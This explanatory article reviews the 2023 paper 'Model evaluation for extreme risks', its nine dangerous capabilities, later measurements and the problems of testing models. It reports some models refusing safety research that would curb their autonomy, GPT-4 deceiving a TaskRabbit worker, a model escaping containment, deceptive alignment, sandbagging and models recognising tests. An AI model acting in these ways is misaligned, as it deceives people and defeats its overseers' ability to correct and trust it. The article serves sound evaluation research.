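# "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) and its list of dangerous capabilities

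## The 2023 paper and the risks it calls extreme

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* is a paper on AI safety and governance by Toby Shevlane of the AI company Google DeepMind, Sebastian Farquhar and nineteen co-authors. They propose that companies building the most capable AI systems should test them for abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, and should base their next decisions on the results. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Shevlane and colleagues published it on 24 May 2023 and revised it that September.

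Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others came from eleven more organisations, including the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic, four universities, and research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written out by engineers. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. A large language model, for example, can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write computer code. Shevlane et al. worry most about "frontier" models, which are close to or beyond the average ability of the most capable existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. More capable models can do harm in more ways, and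 researchers understand novel models less well. Shevlane et al. call their definition of "frontier" loose. Calculating "average ability" would require deciding which tests to include and how to weight them.

Model evaluation means testing a model to learn its properties. By 2023 researchers had many evaluations for gender and racial bias, toxic language, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. Very few tested for the risk of mass harm, but some work had begun. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Self-proliferation is the ability to escape a controlled environment, obtain money and computing power, and run copies of itself. OpenAI and its "red teamers", people who look for faults by attacking a system, had checked whether GPT-4 could carry out cybersecurity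 operations and buy certain chemicals. At DeepMind, Mary Phuong was leading work on "Make-me-say", a game in which a model tries to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team, argued in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that future systems might be very dangerous, so someone should check them before developers build them, and certainly before they get access to the internet. An online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous abilities, both held in February 2023, contributed to the paper. Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise the workshop and then co-wrote the paper. The case for more testing came largely from people who were already testing models or working for the companies whose models needed it.

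### What counts as extreme

Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks as risks of harm that is extremely large in scale, "even relative to the scale of deployment". They measure scale either by physical and economic damage (tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage) or by disruption of the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption are a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments and other human-led organisations.

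A risk can count as extreme even if it falls far short of human extinction. An attack that killed 30,000 people would qualify. To show that others shared the concern, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The social and political measure is much harder to apply than the physical one because it includes no figures. Careful people could disagree about whether social media had already eroded public discourse enough to qualify.

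Large-scale harm falls within the paper's scope only if it comes from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, or from misalignment, where a model pursues goals or shows behaviour that its developer and user did not intend. Shevlane et al. set aside two other kinds of risk, and hard cases of each show what the definition leaves out.

Structural risks depend especially on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. Suppose that thousands of employers replace clerical staff with a model that works as advertised, and wages collapse across the occupation. Nobody has misused the model and it has done nothing unintended, yet the losses could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The authors leave such cases out because the causes lie mostly outside the model, so testing it reveals less about them. In the company's announcement of the paper, *An early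 warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), Shevlane conceded that such risks could "slip through the net".

Testing a model can reveal little about harms that depend on social forces, which is a fair reason for not expecting much of the tests. But the paper's definition of extreme risk includes damage to public discourse and to the power of governments, and both depend heavily on social forces. Its scope covers a model that talks individual voters into false beliefs but probably not a slow decline of public debate as cheap machine-written text fills the internet, although both end in the same harm. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024) argues more broadly that lists of AI harms direct attention towards whatever testers can detect in a model and away from the settings where people use it. Shevlane and colleagues are at least open about choosing their scope partly by what the tests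 can measure. Still, a minister who hears that a model has passed its "extreme risk" tests may not know that they don't cover mass unemployment.

The other exclusion covers models that perform important tasks incompetently. In their essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that if a military built AI into an autonomous nuclear strike system, unexpected behaviour could kill millions. They think a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one. Despite its extreme scale, this risk falls outside the scope of "Model evaluation for extreme risks" if the fault is plain incompetence, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness are the right tools for finding it.

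Separating incompetence from misalignment makes sense, but the boundary is unclear. A system that launches missiles because it misread a radar signal is incompetent, while one that launches them because training gave it an objective its designers never intended is misaligned. The two might look identical from outside, and "Model evaluation for extreme risks" offers no rule for telling them apart.

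### The argument in four premises

Shevlane and colleagues do not number the steps of their case, but it comes down to four claims.

1. Training produces abilities in general-purpose models that developers neither intend nor foresee.
2. Some of these abilities could cause extreme harm, through misuse or misalignment.
3. Testing can reveal these abilities in time.
4. Companies and governments can make their decisions depend on the results.

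If all four hold, developers should test for dangerous abilities and act on what they find.

The claim about unforeseen abilities had the best evidence in 2023. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers discovered that it did significantly better on some problems when a prompt led it to write out its reasoning step by step. Shevlane also pointed to DeepMind research in which AI systems learned to pursue the wrong goal even though their trainers had rewarded them correctly.

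In 2023, Shevlane et al. forecast that some AI capabilities could cause extreme harm. They called it "plausible (though uncertain)" that future systems would be able to mount cyberattacks, manipulate people into harmful acts or design weapons, and they listed nine such dangerous capabilities. They add in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they try to cause harm on this scale. This can be read as reassuring, since a model would have to help such a group a great deal before it succeeded. But it also suggests that people have been protected partly by attackers' lack of skill, which a model might supply. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material, so the same model can pose very different risks depending on whether a novice, an expert or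 a state is using it.

The argument depends most on the premise that testing works in time, which is also the easiest premise to doubt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) separates two assumptions behind it. The first is that a model probably cannot cause harm with an ability it does not show in tests, and the second is that evaluators will see early signs of a dangerous ability before it arrives. The GPT-3 episode is evidence against the first, because someone who tested that model in its early months could have concluded that it lacked a skill when they had only failed to find the right prompt. The second faces a problem that Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge. They want developers to test small models to forecast what larger ones will do, but some abilities appear only at the larger scale.

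The first and third premises are in tension. If models often surprise their makers, there is more reason to test them but less reason to trust a test that finds nothing. Testing would still be worthwhile if it caught only half of all dangerous abilities, provided that nobody treated a pass as proof of safety. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists misplaced trust in results among the limits of its proposal and calls evaluation necessary but "not sufficient".

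Institutions have to make decisions depend on evaluation results, because better testing can't ensure that. Shevlane et al. compare AI with food, drugs, airliners and cars, whose safety standards and regulations rely on tools for assessing risk. They hoped for something similar in AI. Until it exists, the results will affect decisions only if companies are willing to hold back products they have paid to build. Shevlane et al. seem aware of the pressure to release, since they advise developers against making firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

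The four premises also leave unstated the assumption that testing does not do more harm than good. A dataset that measures a dangerous skill can help someone else train a model in that skill, and published results could encourage a government to start a weapons programme. Even a modest test can affect people who are not involved in it. While testing GPT-4, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" treats these as hazards to manage with secrecy and safety protocols, which is reasonable, though secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the tests.

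### First reception

DeepMind announced the paper on 25 May 2023 as an "early warning system", and the press took up the phrase. The fullest early coverage came a day later in *Fortune*, where Jeremy Kahn interviewed Shevlane for *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023). Shevlane told Kahn that any safety standard for releasing AI systems would need tools for working out what a system can do and where it goes wrong. Shevlane added that outside testers would increase accountability and could check developers' safety claims.

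Kahn observed that existing models already had some of the listed abilities, such as cyberattacks and deception, more or less. But Kahn found the paper "less interesting for these specifics than for what its mere existence says" about communication between competing laboratories. OpenAI had refused to publish even basic facts about GPT-4, and Google had said that it too would be less open about how it built its models. That same week a Google executive, Kent Walker, had asked for legal protection so that companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. A joint paper was notable in these circumstances, but it was weak evidence of cooperation, since only three of the 21 authors came from OpenAI or Anthropic and authorship does not commit an employer to anything. Kahn doubted that such coordination would be easy to keep up without government backing.

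The trade press mostly summarised the proposal. The Decoder noted that its recommendations largely matched what the industry was already asking for, as in OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate. Tech Monitor quoted Harry Borovick, general counsel of the legal AI company Luminance, who wanted clear and consistent regulation and warned that the way AI makes decisions "isn't explainable".

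The paper was received more warmly on forums for people concerned about AI catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) shared it on the day of the announcement in *DeepMind: Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Stein-Perlman called it the "first great public writeup" on using evaluations to avert existential catastrophe, and predicted that if AI does not kill everyone, the universal use of good evaluations will probably be a big part of the reason. One reader commented only that "model evals" sounded like jargon that shut outsiders out.

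### The distraction objection

Kahn's article also reported that some experts saw the emphasis on existential risk as a cynical ploy to advertise the power of current AI and distract regulators from harms it was already doing. Kahn's examples of these harms included the reinforcement of racism and sexism, the use of data without consent, underpaid data labellers and job losses.

Richards and colleagues made the charge in response to a public statement of 30 May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a Google vice president, and the other three held posts at Mila, the Montreal institute to which Bengio also belonged. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Making extinction a top priority would therefore take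 attention from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the same complaint in a *Scientific American* piece titled *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, and asked for policy that would keep "the focus on not using this technology to hurt people".

Bengio replied to the objection in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on 24 June 2023, calling it a very important point but denying that anyone had to choose between addressing current harms and future risks. He asked whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. Bengio also argued that alarm about catastrophe was speeding up political discussion of AI regulation in general, which helped efforts to address current harms. He added that both sets of problems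 require many of the same measures, such as oversight, audits and tests for potential harm.

The objection applies more to talk of extinction than to this paper. Richards and colleagues name cybersecurity, manipulation and military misuse among the pressing dangers that deserve more attention, and the tests that Shevlane and colleagues want would address much of this. Richards and colleagues also say that some research on existential risk should continue, but they object to making it a global priority.

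Bengio's claim about shared machinery is only partly right. A law that gives auditors access to a model helps everyone who wants to examine it, but a test of whether the model can help build a weapon doesn't show whether it treats job applicants fairly. The overlap is smaller still because the paper excludes wage losses and incompetent decisions, which are among the harms that critics feared would be neglected. Whether spending money and attention on extreme risks leaves less for present harms is an empirical question that neither the finite-attention argument nor the comparison with sea levels can settle.

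## The nine dangerous capabilities

The second premise holds that a model's abilities could cause extreme harm. Shevlane et al. name nine such abilities and call the list non-exhaustive. Most are offensive, which means they help someone influence people or threaten their security. A few would help a misaligned model evade human oversight. Shevlane et al. left out skills that are useful for almost everything, such as understanding text or browsing the internet, though they accept that these could matter too.

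### What each item means

Cyber-offense and weapons acquisition threaten security most directly. The cyber item covers a whole attack, from finding a flaw to staying hidden inside a network, as well as a coding assistant that inserts subtle bugs into software for later use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on hacking tasks at several levels of human expertise and gave results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The weapons item covers acquiring existing weapons, helping to build new ones and making the discoveries behind them. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues asked both models and expert virologists hard questions about laboratory work with viruses.

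Deception and persuasion are different capabilities, though they are easy to confuse. Deceiving people means giving them a false belief, which takes skill at inventing a believable lie, predicting its effect and keeping track of what to withhold. Persuading people means changing what they believe or do, which a model can do with true statements. For example, a chatbot could use accurate statistics to persuade a smoker to quit. A chatbot that pretends to be a human colleague is deceiving people even if it isn't arguing for anything.

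Jones and Bergen tested that kind of impersonation in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), where judges chatted with a person and a model and had to decide which was which. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a model made more persuasive may say more false things even when nobody asks it to lie.

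AI development and self-proliferation also overlap, but a model can do one without the other. For example, it could invent a better training method under supervision in a company laboratory, or copy itself, unchanged, onto a rented server. Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI development in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, breaks self-replication into smaller tasks, such as renting servers, copying a model's files and passing identity checks.

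The remaining two capabilities are long-horizon planning and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models records of conversations and asked which came from tests. METR, the successor to the ARC team that tested GPT-4, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

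| Capability | What the model can do | A dated measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit flaws in systems, act effectively once inside, evade detection, plant subtle bugs | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025: models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024 |
| Deception | Build believable falsehoods, predict the effect of a lie, keep track of what to withhold, impersonate a human | Jones and Bergen, March 2025: judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a persona. This covers impersonation only |
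| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape beliefs, even towards untruths, promote narratives, get people to do things they otherwise would not | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: further training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
| Political strategy | Do the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence among many other actors | No good measurement of the whole. In September 2026 AI systems came first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest |
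| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, help build new ones, make discoveries that lead to novel ones | Götting and colleagues, April 2025: OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists on questions in their own specialities |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps in many domains, adapt them to obstacles, cope with new settings | METR, November 2026: public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, largely on software tasks |
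| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks, make developers of dual-use AI much more productive | Epoch AI, October 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and deployment apart, know that it is a model, know about its maker and surroundings | Needham and colleagues, May 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at spotting tests and people scored 0.92 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
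| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, escape monitoring, earn money, buy computing power, run many AI systems | Black and colleagues, April 2025: given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 on the hardest versions |

Newer models have surpassed the ones tested for the 2025 figures, so those figures are better read as minimums. Most of the tests also cover only part of a definition. For instance, METR's tasks provide little evidence about whether a model can plan a political campaign. Epoch AI asked for original research, a much higher standard than the paper's clause about an assistant that makes other developers more productive.

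Real events can provide evidence of dangerous capabilities that tests don't. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), mentioned an OpenAI model that had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face the week before. This is a real case of cyber-offense and of one part of self-proliferation, though breaking out falls far short of a model earning money and running copies of itself.

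### Combining abilities

Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, though the model need not have all of them. In their diagram of the "ingredients for extreme risk", two abilities are necessary, plus either of two others. The model or the user can supply each ability, or the user can outsource it to hired people or another AI system. The last ingredient is harmful use, which comes from the user (misuse), the model (a failure of alignment), or both.

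A model can help cause extreme harm with only part of one of the nine capabilities if people supply whatever else the attack needs. Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a country's card payments. It needs a flaw in the payment network, a plan for staying hidden for weeks, and a login, which it could get by fooling an employee or buying a stolen password. The model finds the flaw. The group's leader, who used to work in payments, supplies the plan, and a freelance caller who believes the job is a customer survey gets the login.

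Anyone who tested that model for planning and deception might have found nothing and felt reassured. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This rule is hard to reconcile with the diagram. The payments model is not highly dangerous if only its own abilities count, but if outsiders can supply whatever is missing, almost any model could provide the remaining capabilities someone needs to cause extreme harm.

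A usable rule would have to account for how hard the other ingredients are to get, which depends on the attacker. A retired payments engineer is easier to find than someone who can culture a virus. Shevlane and colleagues call for research into which combinations are most dangerous but don't name any.

### Political strategy and the forecasting test

Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a model capable of political strategy could, for example, score highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations.

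AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), reported that an AI had won for the first time. Humans had taken both places in the spring contest. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the format as about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the US will attack Iran.

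Shevlane now runs a forecasting company, Mantic. In November 2025 he told the forecaster Robert de Neufville that within a few months it would "no longer be clear" that AI forecasting systems were worse than human professionals. That was a good forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

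Some forecasters dispute how much such results show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the benchmark includes questions that are not novel geopolitical problems, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its complaint is specific and easy to check.

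Another analysis of the benchmark, *the copier line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well on those questions largely by repeating the market price.

Even with better questions, a larger problem would remain, because a strategist has to choose between moves and expects other people to respond, while a forecaster only watches events from outside. A strategist might ask, for example, whether a coalition will split if a party leader leaks a document. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

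Causal questions are even harder. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast that links its victory to a later slump doesn't show that electing it would cause one. The institute has started studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

The bots may also win forecasting tournaments for reasons that have little to do with political skill. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He thinks AI's main advantage is the speed and volume of its research, and that its judgement is generally worse than a person's. He compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Campaign managers also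 need to read quickly, but they need judgement too, for example to decide whom to offer a cabinet post.

So a high score is good evidence of some of the social modelling in the definition and weak evidence of the planning. The Cup result isn't enough to record political strategy as achieved, but it still matters because a human strategist can supply the planning and buy the forecasts. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who advises decision-makers about the future, argues that more accurate forecasts won't by themselves be useful to them. If that is right, both this danger and the benefits of better forecasts are limited.

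### What two later lists changed

The closest descendant of the list is in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) sorts these risks into 24 categories. Category 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", names eight of the nine items in nearly the same words. It expands "weapons acquisition" to "weapons development and acquisition" and drops long-horizon planning.

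Category 7.2 also adds "failure in the AI system" to malicious people and misaligned systems as something that may cause mass harm. Shevlane and colleagues had deliberately left plain incompetence out of their scope. Category 7.2 appears in a quarter of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, compared with 63% for unfair discrimination. At least in that literature, attention to dangerous capabilities has not replaced attention to present harms.

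The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of "systemic risk". Cyber-offense, weapons acquisition and AI development from "Model evaluation for extreme risks" appear there with slightly different wording, and situational awareness appears as "self-reasoning", which includes detecting when a test is under way.

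The drafters merged deception with persuasion. They combined planning with forecasting and "strategising", and dropped the separate entry for political strategy. They split self-proliferation across entries on autonomy, evading oversight and self-replication, but left out the detail about earning money to buy computing power. Their additions include learning new tasks, using tools, handling images and audio, controlling physical systems, and capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights.

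A separate list in the same appendix covers ten propensities, or tendencies. Shevlane and colleagues already wanted alignment tests to look for power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. The list adds discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and unreliable performance. A further list covers circumstances such as access to other AI models, the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. These circumstances can include the outside ingredients in the payments example.

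### Ends, means and general skills

These revisions are relevant to the objection that the original list mixes different kinds of things. Acquiring a weapon is close to being a harmful end in itself, while persuasion is a means to many ends, good and bad. Long-horizon planning is a general skill, equally useful for harmful and harmless projects, and it is hard to see why it belongs on the list if understanding text does not. Because the items differ in these ways, a count of how many of the nine a model has would mean very little.

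The two later lists deal with the problem in opposite ways. Slattery and colleagues do not include planning in their category, which makes it more uniform. The European Commission's chapter includes even more general skills but treats them only as sources of risk. It lists the risks separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

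The EU's solution is better. Planning should stay on a list of capabilities to test, because it can turn a model that answers questions about hacking into one that carries out an attack over several weeks. But while a high score for weapons acquisition should raise an alarm by itself, a high planning score should only prompt a closer look at the other capabilities. The objection therefore counts against using the nine as a list of risks, but much less against using them as a list of tests, as Shevlane and colleagues intended.

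### The experts' one-in-five estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how seriously specialists take these capabilities. In late 2025, 272 experts were surveyed in three rounds and could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They rated the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise. On average, they gave category 7.2 a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 12%.

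A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The threshold for deaths is far higher than the tens of thousands in the 2023 paper, but the financial threshold is lower. Axios reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but the experts' answer could equally refer to a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equally severe.

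The figure summarizes experts' beliefs, and there are reasons to think it is too high. The experts gave all 24 categories at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with the pragmatic measures, which suggests they were generally willing to assign substantial probabilities. Category 7.2 also overlaps with the category for weapons and cyberattacks, which scored 21.0%, so adding the two would double-count some of the risk.

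For the second premise, the survey supports the modest claim that many specialists consider extreme harm from such capabilities a real possibility within five years. The specialists rated the category as a whole, so the survey can't show which capabilities worry them most. The category also includes harm from systems that fail, so the results don't isolate misuse and misalignment.

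## What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to use dangerous-capability evaluations to assess to what extent a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations to assess to what extent it has the propensity to do so. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, defines the split more exactly. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, and an alignment evaluation tests under what circumstances it would actually try. For example, a capability evaluation could test whether a model can copy itself to a new server, while an alignment evaluation could test whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

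The answers can differ. Take one capability, finding exploitable flaws in a bank's software:

| | The model does what its user asks | The model pursues aims that nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot find the flaws | Little danger: a thief who asks for help gets useless code | Little harm: the model probes the bank's systems unprompted and gets nowhere |
| It can find the flaws | A thief who asks for help gets a working attack | The model can break in even if all its users are honest |

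An evaluator who tested only for misalignment might approve a model that obediently helps a thief break in. Capability tests alone could not distinguish that model from one that breaks in unprompted, although the two need different remedies. A weak, misaligned model does little harm today, but its developer should still worry, because the same training methods at a larger scale could produce a strong model with the same fault.

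### The burden of proof

Shevlane et al. (2023) propose a pessimistic rule of thumb, which assumes that a model will be misused or is misaligned and judges it by whether it could then do extreme harm. A model too weak to do such harm passes, whatever its tendencies. Before deploying a capable one, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended, based on alignment evaluations and not just on a lack of observed misbehavior.

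Assuming misuse is realistic, since a product with millions of users will have some malicious ones. Assuming misalignment is more of a precaution, taken because a developer who wrongly trusts a dangerous model could contribute to tens of thousands of deaths, whereas wrongly distrusting a safe one means losing some months of sales.

Hubinger sketches a similar sequence for deciding whether to train a larger model. If capability tests suggest that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer can go ahead. Otherwise, the developer should train it only if alignment tests are good enough to give confidence that the model won't try. In 2023 Hubinger thought that developers could manage for a while without good alignment tests because most models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though this would change as capabilities grew.

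### What alignment tests look for

Shevlane and colleagues want alignment evaluations to check whether a model:

- pursues long-term, real-world goals that differ from those its developer or user supplied
- seeks power
- resists being shut down
- can be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests
- resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

Resisting malicious users is the only desirable behavior on the list, and it concerns misuse. It still belongs among the alignment tests because it depends on what a model does with an ability it already has.

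Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, because a model has to behave well across very different settings. A chatbot's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They suggested three ways to cover more situations. Testers can use AI systems to write many more scenarios than people could. They can also target the settings most likely to expose a fault, for instance with a "honeypot", a staged opportunity to misbehave. And since nobody can foresee every situation, researchers also need to understand generalisation, or why behaviour in one setting does or doesn't carry over to another.

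"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also calls for research on models' internals, namely their weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs). The aims include checking how a model represents its goals and detecting when its output contradicts information inside the model.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), by a British government team, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a range of situations while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. The team varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work threatened to change the model under test, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms. The team acknowledged that it might not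 catch a model with a propensity for sabotage, since such a model might act only when it was highly likely to get away with it.

Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. Much of the research they refused would have reduced a model's autonomy or contributed directly to their own training. These refusals are hard to classify using the list of behaviours because they could come from a well-behaved model rejecting a dubious request or from one protecting its own autonomy against its developer, and the transcripts might look much the same.

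### When a model fails a test

One objection to the third premise, that testing works in time, is that a test may miss an ability only because the testers used poor methods. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that researchers don't know a model has, such as GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. Elicitation means bringing out such abilities through better prompting or further training.

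How much a model's failure at a task proves depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. Philosophers often say that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Anna can swim, for example, if she would succeed in swimming if she tried. The same definition can apply to models if "trying" means only that the best explanation of a model's output is that it was aiming at the task. A model then has an ability if, under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of sampling its answers, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

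Testers can check whether a model is trying in this thin sense. Suppose a model reports a flaw in line 12 of a program. If it is looking for flaws, its answer should change when someone repairs line 12 and stay the same when someone only renames the variables. A model that reports a flaw in line 12 of every program will sometimes be right, but its correct answers are not evidence that it can find flaws.

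On this definition, testers can prove an ability by finding one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds, but to prove an inability they would have to rule out all the conditions they haven't tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* likewise says that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A refusal is even weaker evidence of inability than a failure, because a model that declines to write an attack wasn't trying to write one. Testers who want to know the most a model can do therefore have to get past its refusals.

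The best way to answer this objection is to train the model on the task before testing it. In one of Hubinger's examples, testers collect multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, train the model on a random portion of them and test it on the rest. Failing on purpose then becomes very difficult, because the training rewards right answers. The model would have to interfere with how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking, and Hubinger expects this to stay hard until models are well beyond human ability. Training by trial and error is less reliable, because a model can hide an ability by never attempting the action that its trainers would reward.

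Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns of "more boring failures". For example, a model might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or it might need more demonstrations than the testers have. Capability tests are still useful. If a tester trains a model on a task and gives it good tools, and it still fails, that is decent evidence that a criminal with fewer resources will fail too, at least until somebody finds a better method.

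Training doesn't help with alignment tests, though, because once testers have trained a model to do something, they can no longer tell whether it would have done so without the training. Hubinger concludes that the behavioural tests that could stay trustworthy as models advance are mainly capability tests.

### Models that recognise tests

An alignment test has to observe a model's ordinary tendencies without changing them, so it can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Shevlane and colleagues discuss this danger as "deceptive alignment", in which a model with situational awareness could deliberately behave well during an evaluation. Hubinger doubts that more realistic tests can solve the problem, because a cautious model could assume that it is always being tested until it sees something no tester could fake. Paul Christiano, one of the 2023 paper's authors, gives the example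 of the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to emerge naturally. A record's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. With the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a randomly chosen test would outscore a randomly chosen real session about 89% of the time. The figure for the weakest model was about 76%, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

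The results here also depended on elicitation. Questions that drew accurate answers from one model could draw answers little better than chance from another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Testers who used the same questions for every model would have underestimated some of them. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

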